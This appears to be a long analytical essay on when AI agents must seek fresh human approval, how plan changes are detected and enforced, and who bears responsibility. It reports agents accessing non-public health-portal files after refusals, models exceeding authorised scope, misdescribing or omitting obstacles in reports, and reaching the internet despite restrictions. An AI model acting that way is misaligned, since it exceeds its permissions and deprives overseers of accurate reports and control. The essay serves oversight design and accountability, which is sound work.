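The Australian case began in June 2026, when an internal OpenAI agent was working on a harmless request to research medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

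OpenAI told the agency responsible for the portal that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records or deleted anything. Officials cited in BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* said the agent's contact with three other government websites was authorised access to public information.

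This is close to the disk example. The agent was still trying to answer the question about spending when it opened files nobody had allowed it to read. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement saying that its models were attempting "to look up answers" and "took actions we did not intend". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had met clear refusals and not accepted them, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report.

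The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the case is weak evidence of how often a commercial agent would do the same. The delay in notifying the agency is worrying regardless. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, and the company emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

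OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports his claim that this let OpenAI notify the state of New South Wales within 48 hours of another case of improper access. In November, the Australian government accepted the recommendations of an urgent review, including mandatory reporting of such incidents.

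### A model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. In some tests it also inaccurately described what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

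Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent on difficult tasks and keeping it from unauthorised behaviour. Training an agent not to give up also trains it to keep going after it has run out of permitted options, unless the training gives equal weight to stopping.

OpenAI's early-September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI designed the test after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

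But Mint also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated supply-chain attacks that nobody had authorised. The two tests therefore rank the models in opposite orders. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes its safety tests, acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested limits what the results can show. A firm shouldn't relax its limits because of one good score, and it should repeat its own tests whenever the model behind its agent changes.

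OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI's summary of its safety tests, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment, but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI says it is investigating why, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

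Someone who approved a plan needs to know what obstacles the agent met. If the agent reports only that it copied the records to extra storage, the manager has little reason to look further. She would know to ask how the agent got access if it also reported that it was denied at first.

### Changes that need fresh approval

These cases suggest that the agent should stop and get a new answer from the manager when any of the following is true:

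- The new plan needs a system, data set, recipient or permission outside the approved scope.
- A person or an access control has refused something that the plan depends on.
- The result would differ from what she asked for, or the plan drops a check on that result.
- An irreversible step is new, or comes earlier than she approved.
- The plan would exceed a limit on money, time or the number of attempts.

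Retrying the failed copy triggers none of these until the agent reaches the limit on attempts. Switching to a new copying tool on the same server doesn't trigger them either, although the tool might store dates differently. The firm can accept that risk if the final comparison checks dates as well as counting records. The firm can give the agent a lot of freedom over the method as long as the agent can't change the test the method has to pass.

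OpenAI gives developers similar advice. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes suggested prompts that tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. The prompts also tell it to stop when the scope changes significantly, when something blocks it or when the user has to decide, and to check in before irreversible or destructive actions.

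These prompts leave the model to decide whether a change of scope is big, although GPT-6.1 Astra did badly at staying within scope. The model also has to decide what is reversible. Skipping the damaged records is reversible while the old table exists, so the agent could skip them, mention the assumption and carry on. The plan's last step would then delete the only copy of those records.

### Comparing the new plan with the approved one

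The obvious way to detect such changes is to compare the old list of steps with the new one. But most differences between the lists will be harmless, and a dangerous change may barely alter the wording. It is more useful to compare what each plan would touch and what it would produce. For the skipped records, the comparison might look like this:

```
              Approved on Friday        Proposed at midnight
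Result        48,210 customers          48,010 customers
Reads         old database              old database
Writes        new database              new database
Deletes       old table, after a        old table, after a
              full match                match of copied records
Sends to      nobody                    nobody
Spends        $0                        $0
```

The systems, recipients and spending are the same in both plans, so a check of those alone would pass the new plan. But the result and the condition for the deletion have changed. The manager can quickly see both changes only because someone wrote down on Friday how many customers the new database should contain and when the agent could delete the old table.

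A new plan is within scope only if the manager has already approved everything it needs. If it needs even one more item, the agent must get a new answer from the manager before continuing, however useful the rest of the plan is.

The software should always compare the new plan with the one the manager last approved, not with the agent's own latest revision. Suppose the firm lets the agent leave out up to 0.5% of the customers, or 241 records, without asking. If the software compares each revision with the previous one, ten revisions could each drop 0.5% of the remaining customers. The agent would then leave out about 4.9% of all customers, or some 2,360 records, without asking. If the software compares each revision with Friday's approved plan, the agent has to ask before leaving out more than 241 records.

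Comparing plans can only catch effects that the plans reveal. The `make migrate` command described earlier deleted three tables, and nobody would have found that in a list of steps. The software therefore also has to check each action, using the real target and values. The list of obstacles should come from recorded errors and refusals, since an agent may leave obstacles out of its own report.

### Limits that software can enforce

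Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose in *Agent-Native Applications* that such limits be written in a file separate from the agent. The file lists the tools, data and outside addresses each agent may use, the points where a person must approve, and the caps on cost and time. In one example, a coordinating agent may make at most 25 tool calls and start at most three helper agents. The whole job may cost no more than $1 and run for no more than three minutes, and a person must be asked before any agent writes a note.

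Software between the agents and their tools compares each action with the file. It can allow the action, block it, modify it (by removing confidential text, for instance) or send it to a person. It can also check whether an earlier approval covers the action, so the person doesn't have to answer the same question again.

The coordinating software may propose new permissions or a different arrangement of agents. A separate program with fixed rules then checks each proposal against the limits in the file. The coordinator can't change the file or switch off the checks, and someone else has to authorise any extension of the limits. So an agent that finds a persuasive reason to use the finance department's storage still can't give itself permission.

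Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype and ran it 50 times on each of three example applications, with deliberate faults in half of the runs. A script approved every request for human review, so the runs show that the software pauses in the right places but not that people would make good decisions when it does. The design works only if every relevant action passes through the checks. If the agent can reach a database by a route that bypasses them, the limits in the file don't apply there.

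For the customer records, the firm could enforce several limits without consulting the agent:

| What the firm wants to limit | What the software does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and data | Issues a login that opens only the two databases | The agent damages records inside them |
| Deletion | Withholds the right to delete until the comparison has passed | The comparison tests the wrong thing |
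| Recipients | Blocks uploads and messages to any address not on a list | The agent sends too much to a listed address |
| Money, time and attempts | Stops the job at a fixed cap | The agent does harm before reaching the cap |
| The result | Counts the customers and checks a sample of their details | Nobody wrote a test for the part that failed |

The first four of these limits need no judgement from a model while the agent is working, but the last depends on how well the firm described its goal.

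Some limits in commercial products depend partly on a model's judgement. Anthropic's check is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the firm. A user who wants such an action has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. This is stricter than an ordinary rule, but a model still has to classify the action correctly. The software also looks up whether code is going to a public, private or trusted destination. This is a factual question, so it should be easier to get right.

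Even a fixed limit can fail. Mint reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train without internet access reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It has also built a central system that can both monitor a task and stop it. The database firm's alarms should also be able to stop the agent, because an alert at midnight is of little use if the agent keeps working until the manager wakes up.

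### How many questions remain

A reasonable objection is that strict triggers will bring back constant prompting. If every new folder or web address counts as a change of scope, the manager will soon click "allow" as carelessly as Anthropic's testers did.

How many questions the manager gets depends on how many decisions the triggers exclude. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent takes 500 actions overnight and changes its plan 30 times, and three of those changes go beyond what she approved. She would get 500 questions if she had to approve every action, 30 if she had to approve every new plan, and three if the agent used the triggers.

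Some evidence suggests that an agent can work under such limits without running into them constantly. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May included at least one block by the automated check. A blocked agent often finds another permitted route, so the share of sessions that needed a person may have been lower. But the figure comes from the seller and covers only one customer, and the triggers here are stricter in places. For example, the check might well allow an agent to skip 200 records.

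The manager can also answer some questions before they arise. On Friday, she could allow the agent to use up to 100 gigabytes on a named second disk until Monday if the first one fills up. The midnight request for space would then already be approved. She would need to keep the permission narrow, because "use whatever storage you need" would also prevent the question but would cover the finance department's storage too.

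When the agent has a question she didn't foresee, it can keep working on anything that doesn't depend on her answer. OpenAI's guide describes a tool that lets GPT-6.2 do this. Each question then delays less of the work, though the number of questions stays the same.

The objection is strongest for exploratory work. If the manager asks the agent to find out why the order system is slow, neither of them can list the relevant systems in advance, and with a strict list the agent would have to ask for approval at every new server. The firm would do better to give the agent broad permission to read and very narrow permission to make changes. The firm still has to keep confidential data out of the agent's reach, since most of what the agent did on the Medicare portal was read files.

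## Who answers for a plan that a person approved

Suppose the agent deletes the old table at midnight, and the firm loses a third of its customer records. The log shows that on Friday the manager approved a plan that included "delete the old table". Her employer, the customers and perhaps a court will want to know whether the loss is her fault.

### When approval makes a person answerable

It is fair to hold someone responsible for an approval if she knew what the agent proposed, had time to judge it and had the authority to refuse. The manager met these conditions for the plan as written, since on Friday she saw the six steps, had the afternoon to read them and could have said no. But she didn't know that the agent would delete the table before the copy was complete, so her approval doesn't make her answerable for that.

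The conditions can fail separately. If the agent phones her at midnight with an accurate count of the records and she must answer within a minute, she has the knowledge and the authority but not the time. If her boss has told her that the order system must open on Monday whatever happens, she may understand the danger and still be unable to refuse.

A person can also be to blame for not meeting a condition. If the manager had all afternoon and approved the plan after three seconds, not knowing what was in it doesn't excuse her. It is harder to blame her if she was answering her fiftieth prompt of the day, since people approve most dangerous commands at routine prompts. Whoever gave her that job shares the responsibility.

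### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can end up taking the blame, even if she had little control over what happened. The operator then shields the technology from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error, but the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the chain of failures and had kept the reactor running.

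Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Airbus had begun replacing this type of sensor, but not yet on that aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilots a specified time to take over, so, as Elish points out, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially malfunction.

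An approval prompt can have the same effect. If the manager approves the deletion while half awake, the vendor can say that its product worked as designed because the agent stopped and asked her.

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, and a few famous accidents can't show how often this happens. She also gives a counterexample in the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. In that case, the blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and the accidents had been under investigation for months before the press reported them.

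The operator in a crumple zone may also be at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. US investigators later found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety planning and supervision of drivers. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was the only person convicted, although several people had helped to cause the failure.

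### Rules that make a bad system acceptable

Requiring human approval can also protect the people who chose the system. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, some require that an official be able to overrule the algorithm, and some demand "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green argues that people can't reliably provide any of these kinds of oversight, and that the rules therefore make flawed systems look safe enough to use.

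London police believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges do overrule risk-assessment algorithms, but often to detain defendants whom the algorithms recommended releasing.

Green's account of a wrongful arrest in Detroit shows how blame shifts to the people who use a system. Police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they hadn't decided that the city should use such a system.

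Green also argues that better reviewers wouldn't solve the whole problem. If using an algorithm is unjust even when its output is accurate, careful human review only makes the system harder to oppose. He would instead require an agency to justify the algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that people can oversee it in practice, and to get approval from the public or an elected body.

The evidence about reviewers is strong for the decisions Green discusses, which mostly depend on predictions about people. A police officer can't easily check a risk score, but the manager can see at once that the new table has fewer records than the old one. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overruled many of the tool's errors. His claim that oversight rules encourage agencies to adopt bad systems rests on examples, because nobody knows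 which systems the agencies would have rejected without the rules.

A private firm has no elected council to ask, but before relying on the manager, it can still gather the evidence Green demands by testing whether she catches planted errors.

### What it means to be in control

Some philosophers accept that a person's presence isn't enough for human control but think such control is still possible. They want to avoid a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp describes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for it, tracking and tracing, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

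The tracking condition is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. One of their illustrations is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow in the background. It gave the right answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow, which it labeled a wolf.

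The database agent could make a similar mistake. The manager wants every customer to have a working account on Monday. An agent that only tries to make the two record counts match may do what she wants for months and then replace 200 damaged records with blank ones. PocketOS's agent failed the tracking condition more simply, by ignoring its instructions.

The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system, even if that person acted much earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink and drive. Likewise, the manager may be responsible for a deletion the agent made at midnight while she slept, if she gave it unrestricted access on Friday and knew what it might do.

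Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make that check possible. If the operator, through no fault of her own, couldn't have controlled the outcome, responsibility may trace back to the designers. This partly answers Elish, because an investigator who traces responsibility properly won't stop at the nearest operator.

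On this account, an agent can be under meaningful human control without asking about every step, as long as it responds to the right reasons. Asking about every step doesn't ensure that control if the person answering can't understand the questions.

The account is less helpful when people disagree, because it doesn't settle whose reasons should count. The firm may want the order system open by Monday, while customers with damaged records may want it shut until those records are complete. The account also accepts that a system under meaningful human control can still pursue bad goals. Its tracking condition is hard to verify for an agent that may behave differently the next time it meets the same fault.

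### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has turned part of this into law. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the AI Act's text on human oversight as it stood on 27 July 2026. The article applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only moves customer records would probably not be high-risk.

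Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
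- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve a plan or an action in advance. An agent that works by itself could comply if someone watches it and can really intervene. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work.

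The firm using the system has its own duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions time, so anyone objecting that a reviewer has only ten seconds per decision would have to argue that the reviewer lacks "support". The requirement to be aware of automation bias is also weak. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

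These rules don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include hiring and credit. This is 16 months later than originally planned. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, start on 2 August 2028.

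The Act could also create crumple zones. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, predicts that after an accident it will matter how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions. If the instructions tell the manager to verify every deletion, and the firm gives her 200 a day, more than she can verify, she will be the one who failed to follow them.

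### Decisions that are human in name only

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already limits what a firm can achieve by having a person sign off on a decision. Article 22 covers decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, a law firm's summary, lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it.

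In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a machine produced a score and somebody else made the formal decision. A lender in Germany had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving her credit score from the agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision.

The Court disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, explains that the Court relied on the German court's description of the facts, which said that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned that people could lose their right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision if the score didn't count as one. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds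 that the Court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

By the same reasoning, if a bank's agent gathers an applicant's records and recommends refusal, and an employee approves nearly every recommendation, the recommendation may count as the decision, whatever the employee's job title. But the court did not specify how high the approval rate must be, or examine what staff at the bank in that case did with each score.

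A high approval rate is poor evidence that employees are approving recommendations without checking them, because a careful employee will also approve nearly everything if the agent is nearly always right. Green objects to official guidance that treats too much agreement as a sign of automated decision-making, since people often make results worse when they overrule an algorithm. A bank could lower its approval rate without improving oversight by having staff reject good recommendations at random. A better test is whether employees had the relevant documents, took time to read them and changed the outcome when the documents contradicted the agent.

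### The organisation behind the agent

Whether the manager is to blame and whether her firm must pay are separate questions. Customers will usually seek compensation from the firm, and a small Canadian case shows why.

In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could apply within 90 days of buying his ticket, even if he had already travelled. But Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

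Air Canada had suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, including the chatbot's answer, even though no employee had approved that answer. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, doesn't bind other courts and concerns wrong information, not an agent's actions. But a firm would be unwise to expect that blaming the agent will be a better defence when the agent has deleted something. OpenAI had to answer to the Australian parliament after the Medicare breach, although no one had approved its agent's actions.

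Financial regulators also tend to place responsibility first on the organisation. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, consulted until the end of January 2026 on guidelines for managing AI risk, including risk from AI agents. The draft makes a financial firm's board and senior management responsible for overseeing that risk. Human oversight is one of several controls in the draft, along with testing, monitoring and change management, so a bank under such guidelines couldn't rely on an employee's approval as its only safeguard.

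The US military's rule on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, also allows delegation. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and "appropriate" is flexible enough to cover very different weapons. The people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon must still use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

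The directive also covers a situation close to unauthorised replanning. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or seek further input from the operator.

### Three ways to divide the responsibility

None of these laws or rulings settles who is to blame when an agent changes an approved plan. The table shows who it seems fair to blame under the conditions of knowledge, time and authority.

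| What happened | What the manager answers for | What the firm and the agent's developers answer for |
|---|---|---|
| She approved the plan and the agent followed it | Faults she could have found in what she saw, in the time she had | A misleading proposal, or a job that left her too little time |
| She set only the limits and the agent chose the steps | Limits that were plainly too loose for the task | Limits that the software didn't enforce, and risks nobody told her about |
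| She approved the plan and the agent later changed it | The original plan, and any freedom to replan that she knowingly gave | A change beyond her approval, and the lack of a gate to stop it |

Suppose the plan she approved on Friday had put the deletion before the comparison of the two databases. She could have noticed this in a list of six steps, so she would bear a good part of the blame.

If she had set only limits, she might have allowed the agent to use a second disk and forbidden it to delete anything. The agent could then leave out 200 customers without breaking a rule. Whether this is her fault depends on whether she could reasonably have foreseen it. An experienced database manager probably should have set a limit on missing records, while someone who had never used an agent might have assumed that "move the records" meant all of them.

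In the third case, responsibility depends on what the agent changed. If it switched to another copying tool, and she had left such choices to it, she is in much the same position as if she had set only the limits. If it deleted the old table early, she never approved the action that caused the loss. But the firm can't simply pass the blame to the developer, because somebody at the firm gave the agent a login that could delete the only full copy.

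A second approval complicates this. Suppose a colleague on call at midnight approves a new plan without having seen the old one. He may not realise that the deletion has moved. The manager answers for the plan she approved, and the colleague answers for what he could have known from the new one. If the software didn't show him the change, the software is mostly at fault.

### What the record must hold

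An investigator can tell these cases apart only if the software has kept the right details:

- the exact version of the plan that the person saw, with the facts that accompanied it;
- who answered, under a login that the agent can't use;
- when the proposal appeared and when the answer came;
- the answer itself, with any edits, conditions or reasons;
- every later version, what changed, and whether an earlier approval covered the change;
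- what the agent then did, including errors and refusals.

For the customer records, the log might read:

```
Fri 16:10  Manager opens plan v1 (last step: delete old
           table after full match)
Fri 16:19  Manager approves v1 without edits
Sun 00:03  Copy fails: damaged records, disk 97% full
Sun 00:14  Agent writes plan v2: delete old table now
Sun 00:14  Software compares v2 with v1: irreversible step
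           comes earlier, fresh approval needed
Sun 00:15  Agent deletes old table; no answer to v2
```

The log shows that the manager approved one plan and the agent carried out another. It also shows a fault in the gate, which detected that v2 needed approval but did not stop the deletion. Without the version numbers, the log would show only an approval on Friday and a deletion on Sunday, and the manager would look responsible.

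The AI Act's rules on records don't go this far. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but specifically requires the names of the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification. A log could therefore record the agent's actions without showing which plan a person had approved. Under Article 26, firms must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The database firm may want to keep its approval records longer, since a customer who orders once a year could take a year to discover that her account is gone.

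The surrounding software, rather than the agent, should write the record. Even an accurate record can't show whether the manager read the plan, only that she had it open for nine minutes.

Detailed records of a manager's clicks also make it easier to blame her. The firm should record its own role in the same detail, including who gave the agent permission to delete tables, who chose the model, and how many other requests the manager had to answer that day.

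## Which decisions people should keep, and the reasons

The log can show that the manager approved a plan, but not whether she was the right person to decide. The firm has to settle that before the agent starts. Several published proposals address this question, and they have more in common than their titles suggest.

### What the published proposals recommend

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, take the strictest position. They rank systems by how much the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. In a multi-step agent, people control which functions exist, and the model decides which to use, when and how. They oppose developing systems at the top level, where the model writes and runs new code and people have given up control.

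"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" gathers claims about agents from research, product marketing and news reports, and sorts the benefits and risks under 14 values, such as privacy and efficiency. Many of the risks grow as people hand over control. The paper concludes that full autonomy has no clear benefit, but it also says that agents become more helpful as their autonomy increases. Its argument therefore depends on semi-autonomous agents providing most of the same help, which the paper doesn't measure.

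The paper's text opposes agents that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but the top level in its table covers any model that creates and runs code, which would include ordinary coding agents. The narrower definition is easier to defend because it rules out only agents without firm limits.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user at every turn, or let a weak one work alone on a simple task. They think the risks of a fully autonomous agent may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they allow for exceptions, such as work so complex that a person's input would make the result worse, or a closed environment where the agent's actions can't affect anything outside.

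Developers' guidance usually starts from the type of action. AWS suggests no approval for reading, one reviewer for low-risk changes, and stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. In Singapore's guidance, the government agency IMDA similarly recommends human approval at important checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether the oversight still works. In its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the ministry MDDI also tells organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data from the start.

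Anthropic opposes rules that would require people to approve every action an agent takes. It would instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits if regulators agree. It concedes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test it before release, and that in other fields checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it. An opinion article on Mondaq goes further, arguing that people can no longer follow the most complex agents, so other machines should monitor them and report to people in a form they can act on.

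In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing an agent gradually weakens the attention and skill that oversight requires. This is an objection to both approaches, since it would affect someone who watches as well as someone who approves. They want developers to add deliberate pauses at important points, and employers to rotate reviewers and keep their skills in practice. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) also look beyond approvals, to auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering the agent as it works.

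None of the sources recommends human approval for every action, and they broadly agree that decisions with serious consequences need more human control than routine work. They disagree about how much an approval is worth and whether an agent should ever work without someone who can redirect it.

Sorting actions by danger is not enough to show which decisions people should keep. Skipping 200 damaged records determines which customers the firm can serve on Monday, even though it looks like a low-risk change to a database. To choose who should make that decision, the firm needs to know the reasons for leaving it to a person.

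### Four reasons to leave a decision with a person

The manager may know something the agent doesn't. She may have the right to decide, whether or not she decides well. She may have to answer for the result. Or waiting for her may preserve options that the agent's next step would close.

Her advantage in knowledge will shrink as agents improve. She knows that the firm bills the affected customers on Monday, but an agent that could read the billing calendar would know it too. She would keep some advantage, because she may not have made up her mind yet, and an agent can't find out a decision she hasn't made.

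The right to decide doesn't depend on skill. A patient can refuse an operation even though her surgeon knows far more about it. A person must also remain answerable for what an agent does, however accurate it is, since an agent can't compensate a customer. But she doesn't have to approve each action, because she can answer for the limits she set in advance.

Keeping options open matters somewhat less when the agent makes fewer mistakes. It still matters because a long run of successes can't rule out a rare disaster, and because people change their minds even when nobody has made a mistake.

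### Setting or changing the goal

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* points out that an agent can fill some gaps in its plan by doing research, while others are questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. For example, an agent can find out whether the new database can store accented names, but someone who can speak for the firm has to decide whether it would rather open on time or have complete records. That decision remains the manager's even though a better agent may be able to predict her answer more accurately.

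People often set poor goals, and the manager may not know what she wants until she sees what is possible, so the agent has good reason to suggest another goal. It shouldn't adopt one without telling her, even if that might serve her better than following her request, because she can't correct a guess she doesn't know about. The agent can still set itself smaller targets within its scope, such as freeing 20 gigabytes, as long as the result has to pass the test she agreed to on Friday.

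Sometimes it is unclear whether the goal has changed. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent researching the economic effects of AI finds an article behind a paywall. When the user works as a collaborator, the agent tells her and she decides to skip it. When she is only an approver, the agent asks for any logins it needs but otherwise ignores articles it can't open. Skipping one article makes little difference if she wanted an overview, but if she asked for every study on the subject, skipping it changes the goal and the agent should ask her.

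### Trading one person's interests against another's

Suppose the new disk has room for only 40,000 of the 48,210 customers until a technician arrives on Monday afternoon. Someone has to choose who goes first. The agent can calculate which customers to put first to bring in the most money, but it can't determine from that whether a large order from a shop matters more than a small one from a clinic. The customers who lose out should be able to ask a person for the reason and challenge it, however good the agent's calculations become.

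A person might choose badly, for example because she is tired or favours a customer she likes. Mitchell and colleagues (2025) list consistency as a possible benefit of agents, which don't have moods or get hungry. They also note that language models give inconsistent answers, and that treating everyone the same can disadvantage people who need more help.

Even a perfectly consistent agent would need a rule to apply. The manager could decide that medical customers come first, and the agent could then apply her rule more evenly than she would at midnight. A person with the authority to choose the rule, who may be her boss, still has to choose it.

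A choice that looks technical can turn into this kind of decision. Copying customer records in alphabetical order harms nobody if they will all fit on the disk. But if the disk may fill up halfway, customers near the end of the alphabet could be unable to place orders on Monday because of that order. The agent should ask a person as soon as it has reason to expect this.

### Widening the authorised scope

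Letting an agent do more is different from letting it work longer without asking. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator, so it has a great deal of autonomy and very little power. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise separates an agent's permission to take part in an action from its freedom to proceed alone. At one level, the agent acts only after approval. At the next, it acts alone within fixed limits, and at the highest it can also pass limited authority to other agents.

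The firm can therefore give its agent a lot of freedom if the scope is narrow. People should still decide whether to widen the scope, mainly because the agent has no right to resources that nobody gave it. A more capable agent has no better claim to the finance department's storage. The manager may have no claim to it either, in which case the request should go to the finance department.

The practical objection is that asking people for access may cause a delay and add little safety, because they grant it carelessly. The firm could reduce the number of questions with narrow, temporary grants, such as permission to use 100 gigabytes on a second disk until Monday. Giving the agent broad access at the start would also avoid questions, but it is riskier because any later mistake could do more damage, as it did at PocketOS.

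Shared resources are harder to classify. Suppose the agent finds a disk that all the firm's employees may use for temporary files. The agent's login works, and company policy allows large files there. The agent could reasonably use the disk for its own temporary files. But it would need approval to copy the customer records there, even though it has access to the disk, because every employee could then read them.

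### Irreversible actions with large losses

Deleting the old table at midnight would make it impossible to repair the copy from it, so someone at the firm should be accountable for choosing to delete it rather than wait. Leaving such decisions to people needn't produce many questions, since fewer than one agent action in 100 appears to be irreversible and not all of those could cause a large loss.

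The evidence against human approval is especially troubling here. Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, and if Mitchell and colleagues are right, years of working with agents will make reviewers worse at their job. A firm that relies only on the manager's approval therefore has very little protection.

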